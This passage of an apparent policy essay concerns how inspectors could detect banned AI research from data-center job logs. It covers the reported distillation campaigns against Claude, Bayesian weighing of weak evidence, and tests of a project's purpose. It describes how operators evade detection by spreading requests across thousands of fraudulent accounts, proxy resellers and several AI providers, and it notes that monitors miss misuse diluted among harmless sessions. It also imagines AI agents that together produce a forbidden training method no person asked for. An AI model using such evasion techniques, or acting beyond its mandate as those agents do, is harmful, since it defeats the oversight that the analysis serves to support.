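Companies can also split work across data centers. If a company rents chips from two operators, each operator's log covers only part of the project, and an inspector needs both logs and a reliable way to recognise the same customer in each. When the logs are in different countries, only a body with access to both countries' records can combine them. The draft treaty bans assisting restricted research abroad, but a national agency that sees only its own country's logs may be unable to tell that they show part of a larger project.

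### The distillation campaigns against Claude

The closest real case dates from February 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, accused three Chinese AI laboratories of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic, 2026). The laboratories were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and developers often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. But Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and it said the laboratories had violated its terms by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

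Here, the equivalent of a job record is an exchange, meaning one request and its answer. Many of the requests looked ordinary. Anthropic gave an example, close to prompts it had seen, that asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data and "complete and transparent reasoning". A bank or a hospital might send the same request. Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Each account averaged only about 700 exchanges over the whole period.

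| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the requests sought | Evidence that named the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe versions of political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and the use of tools and computers | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
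| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents and the use of tools | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

The content of the requests was evidence of how the answers would be used. DeepSeek's prompts, for example, asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A model in training can learn from thousands of such explanations, whereas an ordinary customer would rarely need them. But the content could not identify who was collecting the answers, since any company training a model might want the same material.

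Anthropic needed other evidence to show that the accounts were working together. DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Payment and timing are each weak evidence of a link, but here both connected the same accounts as the repetitive requests did. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also try new models, but a simultaneous change of that size suggests central control.

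Anthropic then tied the accounts to the laboratories using metadata, which is information about a request other than its content, such as when it arrived and the internet address it came from. Anthropic also compared addresses and technical infrastructure. It said that industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms, but not which of the three attributions the partners had supported. Without this evidence, Anthropic would have had a convincing case that somebody was distilling Claude but little basis for saying who.

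Even good links between accounts could have misled the company, because the laboratories bought access from proxy services that resell Claude through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. An investigator who grouped accounts by payment method or internet address might therefore mistake all of a reseller's customers for one laboratory.

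This happened in a later case, at least in that several laboratories used the same accounts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) accused seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which used two main pools of accounts. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time.

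The September figures show how much the choice of unit matters. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account. A simple limit on each account's use might have caught many of them. Moonshot had been secretly passing some of its customers' questions to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. Over ten days it sent almost 300,000 such requests through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged between five and six a day, too few for anyone to notice by looking at one account.

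In another case, the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people had used Claude through intermediaries that saved and sold the exchanges, so analyzing the accounts alone would not have led to SenseTime. An inspector could face a similar problem if a restricted project used files that other teams had made for permitted reasons. The files would link those teams' jobs to the project, but the teams might know nothing about it.

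Anthropic also said that MiniMax had set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service offered American models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic took this selection as evidence that MiniMax had created the service to harvest exchanges. That may be right, but a business reselling American models to people who can't otherwise get them would offer the same selection, so the hidden ownership is better evidence.

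An operator can also split activity between AI companies. The September report describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps in which Claude posed as human users. A second company's model suggested replies to paid workers, and a third model produced pictures. Anthropic said the deception was not visible in any single exchange, and each provider's logs covered only its own part of the operation. Similarly, the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses six companies of spreading their distillation requests across providers to avoid detection at any one of them.

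Anthropic had an advantage that an inspector would lack, because the accounts broke its rules whatever their purpose. Their owners had used false identities or were in a country where Anthropic does not sell access. A workgroup with a restricted project would be allowed to use the data center. But the inspector should have better evidence of which jobs belong together, since the operator knows who its employees are and its records can show which job read which file.

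### Replies and doubts

None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. Much of the early criticism concerned Anthropic's own conduct. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes commentators pointing out that the company had itself been accused over how it gathered training data, including in a copyright case that it settled for $1.5 billion. This criticism has no bearing on whether Anthropic linked the right accounts, although the charge of hypocrisy may be fair.

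Anthropic's accusations call for caution because it described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the links. It also competes with the laboratories it accused, and it used the February announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs. This makes Anthropic's claim about DeepSeek more plausible, though OpenAI was describing activity on its own service.

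The dispute became political in April, when the White House accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had built its new model, Kimi K3, by distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model. Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) reports that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. China rejected the claim and said that its AI industry had made its own progress (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

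A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, which would have left two weeks to train a major model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless". If nobody at Moonshot could have used Fable before July 1, it is unlikely to have shaped most of K3's training. K3 could still have had a late round of training on Fable's answers, and Xian's reply doesn't cover the February claims, which concerned earlier models.

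SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies' advisory repeated the allegation about Fable and K3 in September. Anthropic's own report from that month does not support the allegation. It says that only one distillation case involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by another company, Zhipu. Most of the customer requests that Moonshot passed on went to Opus, a different Claude model. The agencies may have had other evidence, but they were probably not an independent check on Anthropic's account in general, because Anthropic had said it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, and the advisory includes the same detail about MiniMax switching models within 24 hours.

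Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry sent outside office hours, according to 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", and adds that Anthropic's September counts cover different periods. The totals for Alibaba and Moonshot can be compared because both run from May to July, but those for DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi each cover only two to three weeks. Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%.

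None of these replies addresses the evidence about payments, timing and metadata. The claim that particular Chinese models learned from the harvested answers has weaker support. Anthropic's logs can show that somebody collected an answer, but the laboratories trained their models on their own computers, which those logs don't cover. An inspector with a laboratory's job records could check whether a training run read the files where the laboratory had saved Claude's answers.

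## Adding up weak evidence from many jobs

Once the inspector has linked the jobs, they must judge how much the jobs prove together. The CIA faced a similar problem in the mid-1970s, when it wanted to estimate the chance of war in the Middle East from a stream of minor news. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes a procedure in which analysts rated one item at a time and a formula combined the ratings. In one worked example, an analyst who sees a 10% chance that Israel is about to attack Syria hears Israel's finance minister say that the economy is in a state of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks the minister would be 99% likely to say this before an attack and 80% likely to say it otherwise. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.24, which raises the chance only from 10% to 12%. But there were many such items, and enough small changes in the same direction could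 add up to a large change in the estimate.

### Multiplying the ratios

The formula is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Prior odds are the odds before the inspector considers the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

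Each LR is the likelihood ratio of one piece of evidence. *Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence* points out that the ratio is a valid measure of evidence only if the two hypotheses exclude each other and cover every possibility. "No restricted project" therefore has to include every innocent explanation.

Suppose that 400 of a workgroup's jobs each look very slightly more like a restricted project than like ordinary work, with a likelihood ratio of 1.02. The product is 1.02⁴⁰⁰, or about 2,755. If the prior odds are 1 to 10,000, the posterior odds are about 0.28 to 1, or a probability of about 22%. With the base rate of one in 500 assumed earlier, the probability would be about 85%. Either way, 400 nearly worthless observations seem to add up to a serious suspicion, much as Randolph argued they could in *Al-Adahi*.

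Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each ratio takes account of the evidence already counted. The second job's ratio must be the probability of seeing that job given the first job and a restricted project, divided by its probability given the first job and no restricted project. The inspector can use the second job's stand-alone ratio only if the first job doesn't change that ratio.

*Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence* (Juchli, Taroni and Aitken, 2025) shows how treating related pieces of evidence as independent can overstate their combined weight. In one murder investigation, shoe marks at the scene matched the model and size of the husband's shoes. The size match had a ratio of about 200 by itself, but only about 30 after allowing for the model, presumably because large feet are more common among people who wear that shoe. Multiplying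 the stand-alone ratios would have given about a million instead of 160,000.

Earlier evidence can also leave a later item with almost no value. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick imagines a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. Troop movements normally suggest an invasion. But after weeks of threats, the only plausible peaceful explanation is that the large country wants to frighten its neighbour. It would probably move troops to do that too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

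The same thing can happen with job records because "innocent" covers several kinds of team. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) explains that the bottom half of the ratio needs a weight for each alternative explanation and the probability of the evidence under it. In the earlier example, tuning training code and generating synthetic text in the same week had a ratio of 3, because 30% of restricted projects and 10% of innocent workgroups did both. Suppose a tenth of innocent workgroups develop AI models and 80% of those show the pattern, while 2% of the rest do, which averages to about 10%. If the inspector has already counted evidence that this workgroup develops models, the right comparison is 30% with 80%. The ratio falls to about 0.4, so the pattern is now evidence against a restricted project.

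### Jobs that repeat one another

The 400 jobs are unlikely to be independent. Researchers often write a script that launches the same training run many times with slightly different settings, so whatever makes one run look suspicious will probably make the others look suspicious too. If 20 scripts each launched 20 near-identical jobs, the inspector has only about 20 independent pieces of evidence, and 1.02²⁰ is about 1.5.

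Most jobs are neither copies nor completely independent. Survey statisticians have a formula for the equivalent problem of interviewing several people from one household, who tend to give similar answers. It gives the effective number of independent observations as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of observations and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Here, *ρ* measures how far jobs in a workgroup tend to look suspicious together for reasons other than a restricted project. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are copies. Raising 1.02 to the effective number gives an approximate product. It is only an approximation, because the formula was made for averages and assumes that every pair of jobs is equally correlated.

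| Correlation | Effective number of jobs | Approximate product | Probability, from prior odds of 1 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 2,755 | 22% |
| 0.001 | 286 | 288 | 2.8% |
| 0.01 | 80 | 4.9 | 0.05% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.5 | 0.015% |

A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice in a plot of the data, but it leaves the combined evidence too weak to make the case. Collecting more records wouldn't help much, because the effective number of independent jobs approaches 1/*ρ* as *n* grows. At this correlation, even a million jobs would provide no more evidence than 20 independent ones.

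Scripts are only one source of correlation. Forensic geneticists also multiply ratios, routinely from 8 to 20 places in the DNA. *Sensitivity of inferences in forensic genetics to assumptions about founding genes* (2009) notes that this fails if an unobserved factor affects all the places at once. In a workgroup, such a factor might be an approaching product release, which makes everybody train, tune and evaluate more.

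Repeated evidence of one fact also can't support a conclusion more strongly than the fact itself would. Juchli and colleagues give the example of testing whether a cow is pregnant. Blood and urine tests both look for the hormone progesterone. With the example's invented error rates, a positive result on either test alone has a likelihood ratio of about 49, but a positive result on the other then multiplies this by only 2. The combined ratio of any number of hormone tests can't exceed 99, the ratio for the hormone itself. A positive scan, which detects the fetus instead, multiplies the combined ratio by another 99. Similarly, 400 jobs may prove beyond doubt that a workgroup is developing a model, but if every job is evidence of only that fact, together they are no stronger evidence of a prohibited project than the fact itself.

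People are bad at allowing for this repetition. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, Schum and Martin asked volunteers to judge the strength of evidence in invented trials. When two witnesses reported the same event, the volunteers tended to count it twice. The error disappeared when they answered detailed questions about each step of the reasoning. An inspector should therefore probably have to write down what each job adds to the evidence from earlier ones.

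Dependence can also make a case stronger. If fibres matching a suspect's clothes are found on the seat of a stolen car, and fibres matching the seat are found on the clothes, each find supports the other, because someone who sat there would probably both leave fibres and pick them up. Juchli and colleagues calculate that the ratio for one group of fibres rises from about 90 to about 800 once the other is known. A chain of jobs in which each uses the previous one's results might also be much stronger evidence than the same jobs considered separately. The inspector would have to show that innocent teams rarely produce such a chain, which can't be done by multiplying 400 separate ratios.

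### The jobs left out of the sum

The workgroup ran 2,000 jobs, but the inspector has counted only 400. Suppose each of the other 1,600 looks very slightly more like ordinary work, with a ratio of 0.995. Those 1,600 ratios multiply to about 0.0003. Multiplying that by the 2,755 from the 400 counted jobs gives about 0.9, so the whole log is weak evidence of innocence.

The 400 suspicious-looking jobs were not unusual. With only two kinds of job, ratios of 1.02 and 0.995 mean that suspicious-looking jobs make up 20% of the work of innocent teams and 20.4% of the work of teams with a restricted project (20.4 / 20 = 1.02, and 79.6 / 80 = 0.995). An innocent workgroup would on average run 400 such jobs out of 2,000, which is how many the inspector found. More generally, if some kinds of job have a ratio above 1, others must have a ratio below 1, because the shares add up to 100% for both sorts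 of team. An inspector who lists only the suspicious jobs leaves out the evidence that the team is innocent. Trying many groupings of jobs and reporting only the most suspicious result is a related mistake.

Juchli and colleagues describe an Italian murder case in which this mattered. Prosecutors said that a necklace found in the suspect's apartment belonged to the victim. One laboratory found no human cells and no DNA on it. Months later, a second laboratory found a small amount of DNA that matched the victim, and the court relied on that result. The match had a ratio of 28 on its own, but only 13 after allowing for the two negative results, which had ratios of 0.15 and 0.59. Multiplied together, the three came to about 1.15, so the evidence that the court had treated as moderately strong was almost worthless.

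But if each ordinary job reduces suspicion, a team with something to hide can run thousands of pointless jobs until the total looks innocent. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting AI misuse spread over many sessions, describes a similar weakness in monitors that summarise a user's history, where the rare suspicious item gets lost among many harmless ones. Instead of looking at the share of jobs that are suspicious, the inspector can compare the number of suspicious jobs with the number that similar innocent teams run, since adding pointless jobs wouldn't change how many are suspicious.

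### Labels that may be wrong

The calculations above assume that the inspector knows what each job was. In practice a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into kinds, would label most of them and would sometimes be wrong. The evidence is then the label, not the job. Schum and Martin analyse the same problem for witnesses, whose testimony that something happened is different evidence from the event itself. In the simplest case, their formula for the ratio of a label is

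(*p*₁(*h* − *f*) + *f*) / (*p*₀(*h* − *f*) + *f*)

Here *p*₁ is the true share of jobs of the kind the label describes in workgroups with a restricted project, and *p*₀ is the true share in innocent workgroups. The classifier gives the label to a fraction *h* of the jobs of that kind and a fraction *f* of all other jobs. A perfect classifier has *h* = 1 and *f* = 0, so the ratio is the true one, *p*₁/*p*₀. If *h* and *f* are equal, the label carries no information and the ratio is 1.

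Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of the jobs it is looking for and wrongly labels 5% of the others. The damage depends on how rare the jobs are:

| Share of jobs with a restricted project | Share of jobs in innocent teams | True ratio | Ratio of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 5.1 |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 1.2 |

In the bottom row, nearly all the labels are mistakes whether or not there is a restricted project. This is a problem for the inspector because the most revealing kinds of job are likely to be rare. Even if the labels were independent, the same classifier would reduce each ratio of 1.02 in the running example to about 1.015, and the product of 400 such ratios from 2,755 to about 460. The labels probably wouldn't be independent, since a classifier that mislabels one of a team's jobs is likely to mislabel the next one in the same way.

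A team with a restricted project may also disguise its jobs. If the classifier recognises only 30% of that team's jobs but still recognises 90% of similar jobs elsewhere, the 2.3 in the table falls to about 1.3. Testing the classifier on honest teams would not reveal this.

The inspector therefore needs evidence about the labels as well as about the workgroup. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (Schum, 2013) describes an analysis of the case against Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, two anarchists whom Massachusetts executed in 1927 for murdering a payroll guard. Of the 395 items of evidence that Schum and Jay Kadane considered, 231 bore only indirectly on guilt, mostly by making other evidence more or less believable. For example, Peiser, a factory worker, said he had looked out of a window and seen Sacco at the scene, but a workmate said Peiser had dived under a workbench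 when the shooting started. A power reading might play a similar role for job records by showing whether a job labelled as an evaluation was really a training run.

### Records that are missing

The absence of a record can be evidence too. Schweitzer compares this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is the important clue, and notes that analysts tend to miss such clues because news reports describe events rather than non-events. The CIA's partial solution was to add an item to the list for how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only the listed events would have occurred.

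If a fraction *p*₁ of restricted projects and *p*₀ of innocent workgroups would leave a certain record, the likelihood ratio for its absence is (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀). Scher observes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, which suggests that a restricted project would eventually need a large test run. Suppose 90% of restricted projects would have run one by now, compared with 30% of innocent workgroups. If the log shows no such run, the ratio is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, which divides the odds of a restricted project by seven.

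That conclusion depends on the log being complete. If half of the projects that need a large test would run it in another data center, only 45% of restricted projects would leave the record here, and the ratio for its absence would rise to about 0.8. The 90% figure would also be too high for a project that had just begun. If a record is rare under both hypotheses, its absence is very weak evidence. For example, a record that 2% of restricted projects and 1% of innocent workgroups leave has a ratio of 2 when present and 0.99 when absent.

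Missing records can also point towards a restricted project, if innocent work would normally have left them. A team that says it is building a customer-service model should eventually deploy it. If 80% of innocent teams would have done so by now, but only 20% of teams using that explanation as a cover, the lack of a deployment record has a ratio of 4 in favour of a restricted project.

Gaps in the log need different treatment. Schum and Martin show that a witness's silence, or a party's failure to produce evidence, can sometimes justify a larger change of opinion than testimony would. If the power meter shows that a thousand chips were busy all weekend and the operator has no job records, the gap may be more suspicious than the jobs would have been. But logging systems also crash, so the inspector would need to know how often innocent operators lose a weekend of records before treating the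 gap as concealment.

### Counting components instead

A simpler method is to count how many components of a template appear in the records. The template is a list, written before the search, of what a restricted project would need, such as the five kinds of job in the running example. Counting components has an advantage over multiplying 400 ratios because 100 evaluation jobs count the same as one, which removes most of the repetition caused by scripts.

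The drawback is that a simple count treats all components as equally important. The table gives invented figures for the five kinds of job.

| Component | Restricted projects that have it | Innocent workgroups that have it | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small training run | 98% | 70% | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| Data filtering | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Synthetic text | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.33 |
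| Evaluation | 96% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Code tuning | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |

A workgroup missing only code tuning and one missing only training runs both score four out of five. If the components are independent, the combined ratio is about 2.5 without code tuning but only 0.7 without training runs, because a project to develop a training method would almost certainly include training runs. CIA analysts used a similar method to identify military units from photographs. According to Schweitzer, ten tanks might be 90% likely in a motorized rifle battalion and 10% likely in an infantry unit, and combining many such features often identified the unit even when a few were missing or misleading.

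Components can still depend on one another. If all five are independent, a workgroup with all of them has a combined ratio of about 15, and about 13 of the 499 innocent workgroups should have all five. If the inspector instead finds 60, because teams that develop models for permitted reasons tend to do all of these things, the ratio falls to about 3.4. Counting these workgroups is easy and does not require the inspector to understand why the components go together. A good compromise would be to write the template in advance, weight its components by their ratios, and measure how often innocent workgroups reach each score.

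### Where the ratios would come from

In each ratio, a pattern's frequency among innocent workgroups is easier to estimate than its frequency among restricted projects. If restricted projects are rare, nearly every workgroup in the log is innocent, so the pattern's frequency across the whole log is close to its frequency among innocent workgroups. Its frequency among restricted projects is hard to estimate for the same reason the detection rate is, which is a lack of confirmed examples.

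Inspectors could learn from research that was legal before the agreement. Companies that developed more efficient training methods then may still have the logs, which would show what such projects need and in what order. But those teams had no reason to hide their work, so their records would make detection look easier than it is. Staged projects in which teams deliberately hide some of their work could fill part of that gap.

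The remaining source is expert judgement. Schum argues that this is unavoidable for unique events, since nobody can rerun history to see how often they happen, but that each judgement should rest on evidence about the particular source. The CIA's estimates for military units also began as educated guesses, which analysts later supplemented by studying known units. Its work on wars never reached that stage. Schweitzer reports that the method had been good at predicting that nothing would happen, and that the hostilities in question did not break out in any of the cases studied. Zlotnick likewise complains that surprise attacks are too rare to provide a proper test.

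Small errors in the ratios would greatly change the result. If the true ratio in the running example is 1.01 instead of 1.02, the product of 400 ratios falls from 2,755 to about 54, and the probability of a restricted project falls from 22% to about 0.5%. If it is 1.03, the product is about 136,000 and the probability is 93%. To tell 1.02 from 1.01, the inspector would have to distinguish a 20.4% share of suspicious-looking jobs from a 20.2% share. That would take roughly 160,000 independent jobs from known restricted projects, which nobody is likely to have.

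An inspector should therefore look for a few stronger pieces of evidence. Three independent items with a ratio of 14 each give a combined ratio of 2,744, almost the same as the 400 jobs. Overestimating each of the three ratios by 10% would inflate the combined ratio by only a third, whereas overestimating each of the 400 by 1% would inflate it about fiftyfold.

Some critics doubt that anyone should calculate a total. *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court* (Meester, 2019) argues that a full Bayesian analysis of a legal case is not feasible and that choosing the numbers raises serious problems, but agrees that Bayesian reasoning can stop people from ignoring dependence. The same seems true for job records. The 22% figure deserves little trust, but calculating it shows that it depends on an assumption of independence that is almost certainly false. An inspector who reports a probability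 should also report how much it moves when the ratios and the correlation change.

Even honest analysts may be tempted to adjust their numbers to get the conclusion they want. Schweitzer found that a few CIA analysts did this with their ratings, and that the practice almost stopped when reports no longer showed who gave each rating. An inspection agency could go further by having its experts set the ratios before they know which workgroup they are judging.

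## Telling a forbidden purpose from an innocent one

A likelihood ratio compares how well a restricted project and ordinary work each explain a set of jobs, so the inspector needs to know how the two differ. Individual jobs can't distinguish them, because permitted teams run the same kinds of jobs.

Philosophers have a similar puzzle about people who act together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes John Searle's example of people scattered around a park who all run to a shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers performing there might make exactly the same movements. Only the dancers are doing something together, and Searle thinks the difference lies in what they intend. Someone who recorded only the movements couldn't tell the two groups apart.

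### Plans, drift and results that nobody intended

In the simplest case, one person has a plan. In the running example, the head of the workgroup may want the new training method and assign the 400 jobs to get it. The staff need not share that aim. The encyclopedia gives the example of a graduate student whose physics research the government funds because the United States wants to win the space race, but who only wants a career and a way to pay the mortgage. An engineer who filters text for a restricted project may be equally indifferent to the project, or may not know that it exists.

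If the staff do share the plan, they should also adjust their jobs to fit together. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people share an intention only if they intend their separate plans to fit together. Two people who each mean to paint the same house, one green and the other purple, don't yet share an intention to paint it. Logs might show this kind of adjustment. If a change in the filtered text makes the training runs fail, and somebody fixes the mismatch within the hour, the filtering and training jobs are probably part of a common plan. But a team building a customer-service model would fix it too, so the fix is evidence that the staff are coordinating but doesn't show that their aim is forbidden.

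A permitted project can also become a prohibited one gradually, with no single job that marks the change. For example, a team adapting a model to a company's documents might notice that one way of ordering the text halves the training time. The team might then run a few more jobs to find out why, try the same ordering on other kinds of text, and two months later be developing a general training method.

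Scher suggests requiring high-risk organisations to register their research plans with the inspectors in advance. This would mainly prevent accidents, but it would also make forbidden work harder to excuse. Scher reasons that such work could then happen only if the inspectors had misjudged a plan or the team had evaded registration, which would itself be a flagrant violation. This seems to overlook projects that drift. The inspectors may have judged the original plan correctly, and the team may have followed it until the results suggested a different direction. Scher concedes that it is difficult to predict where research will lead.

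In the third case, nobody intends the result. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to make the company's document models cheaper to train. The agent divides the work among other agents, which filter text, generate examples, tune code and keep whatever improves the score. Together they produce a general training method that the agreement forbids, although the manager never asked for one and no agent was aiming for it. The encyclopedia's closest example is severe environmental damage from many people's separate projects, where no one person has enough effect to intend it. The damage is the same whether or not the polluters count as having acted together.

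The draft treaty focuses mostly on the harm AI research could cause. *Article VIII*, If Anyone Builds It's web version of the draft's research ban, defines restricted research by its subject and effects, and doesn't mention the researchers' intent. Scher and colleagues also want the agreement to prevent people from creating superintelligence by accident. They include a rule that unauthorised AI development exceeding the treaty's computing limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, so an inspector who found an enormous secret training run would not have to prove what it was for. The rule doesn't cover jobs below the limits, which are the ones whose purpose is hard to judge.

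### Three tests of purpose

An intention test defines the purpose of the jobs as whatever the people in charge meant to achieve. The best argument for it is fairness. It would be harsh to punish a team that stumbled on a forbidden method as severely as one that went looking for it, even if their logs are identical. Intentions also help predict what a team will do, because one that wants the method will probably keep trying after a setback. But logs don't record intentions, and a manager can claim an innocent one in the project documents. The test also clears agents that assembled a forbidden method by accident.

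A fit test assesses what the jobs are suited to produce. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) is a good precedent. Japan had been killing whales under a treaty exception for whaling "for purposes of scientific research", and Australia argued that Japan's programme didn't qualify. The judges considered whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable given its stated scientific objectives. They accepted that governments often have several motives and declined to base their decision on what individual officials wanted.

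The International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan's whaling permits were not for purposes of scientific research. Japan had planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year, roughly double the number in its previous programme, although the two programmes had much the same objectives. It later caught far fewer, only 103 in the 2012–13 season, but changed neither its objectives nor its target. By then the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers. An inspector could examine a workgroup similarly by comparing the number of training runs with what the declared project needs and checking whether the team changed its plans when its results changed.

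Judge Yusuf, one of the four judges in the minority, thought this reasoning was seriously flawed. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* points out that the majority called the whaling scientific research and did not find that it was commercial, yet denied that research was its purpose. He had identified a real limitation of the fit test, which is that a poor fit with the stated aim doesn't reveal the true one. The court didn't need to know the true aim, because the rules banned all whaling outside a few exceptions and Japan lost once its exception failed. Small AI jobs, by contrast, are legal unless they belong to restricted research, so an inspector has to show both that the jobs fit the declared aim badly and that they fit a forbidden aim well. Many jobs will fit both aims, since a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general-purpose one.

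One counterfactual test is whether the team would have run the same jobs if it had only the permitted aim. This test works well when motives are mixed. The International Court of Justice used a version of it to judge Japan's research whaling. Japan could sell whale meat to help pay for its research, but it could not kill extra whales to raise money, because the research objectives alone had to justify the scale of the programme. Similarly, if an operator's permitted project needed only 100 of its 400 training runs, that project does not justify the other 300.

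The test can wrongly flag innocent researchers, who also run unnecessary jobs out of curiosity or bad planning. And if a team's permitted work needs all 400 jobs, the team passes even if it intends to use the results for something forbidden. The manager's agents also pass, because the permitted aim was the only one anybody had.

Only the fit test catches all three cases, so it is the best basis for deciding whether research is restricted. Intention could then affect the penalty. The Chemical Weapons Convention already combines the two tests. Its text, published by its inspection body, the OPCW, counts toxic chemicals as weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and their "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". An owner who intended only permitted uses would still be in breach if they held far more nerve agent than those uses required.

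### Inferring a goal from the cheapest route

Plan recognition is a branch of AI that infers goals from actions. In 1993 Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman used it to help programs understand stories. Their method builds a Bayesian network, a diagram of how events affect one another's probabilities. According to *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* (2013), the method gives a probability for each possible interpretation of what happened. The paper also says that the network eventually becomes too large to calculate as observations accumulate, which would be a problem with a million job records.

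Many plan-recognition programs also need a library of known plans to compare the actions with. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) notes that these libraries can be tedious to write and may be incomplete. A library of restricted projects would certainly be incomplete, because it could not include the steps of training methods that haven't been invented yet.

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, did without a library. They gave a planning program a list of possible goals, the available actions and the cost of each action, and let it work out the cheapest plans itself. A goal gains support when the observed actions lie on a cheap route to it. For each goal *G*, the program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions *O* and the cheapest plan that avoids them. If Δ is the first cost minus the second,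 the probability of the actions given the goal is

P(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*β*Δ))

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718 to the power *x*, and *β* is a positive number that sets the assumed strength of people's preference for lower-cost plans. If the actions make no difference to the cost, Δ is zero and the probability is one half. The probability approaches zero as the actions add more to the plan's cost, and approaches one as avoiding them adds more.

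An example shows why the formula uses both plans. Somebody on a grid can move only up, down, left or right, and starts by moving up. The destination may be straight up, up and to the left, or up and to the right. Moving up is on a shortest route to all three. But someone heading up and to the left or right could just as well have started with a sideways step, which would have made the route straight up longer. The first move therefore favours the destination straight up.

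Suppose the workgroup in the running example runs a sweep, a batch of small training runs used to test different settings. The compute figures below are invented and are in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour).

| Aim | Cheapest plan with the sweep | Cheapest plan without it | Δ | Probability of the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt a model to company documents (permitted) | 240 | 200 | +40 | 12% |
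| Develop a new training method (forbidden) | 960 | 1,000 | −40 | 88% |

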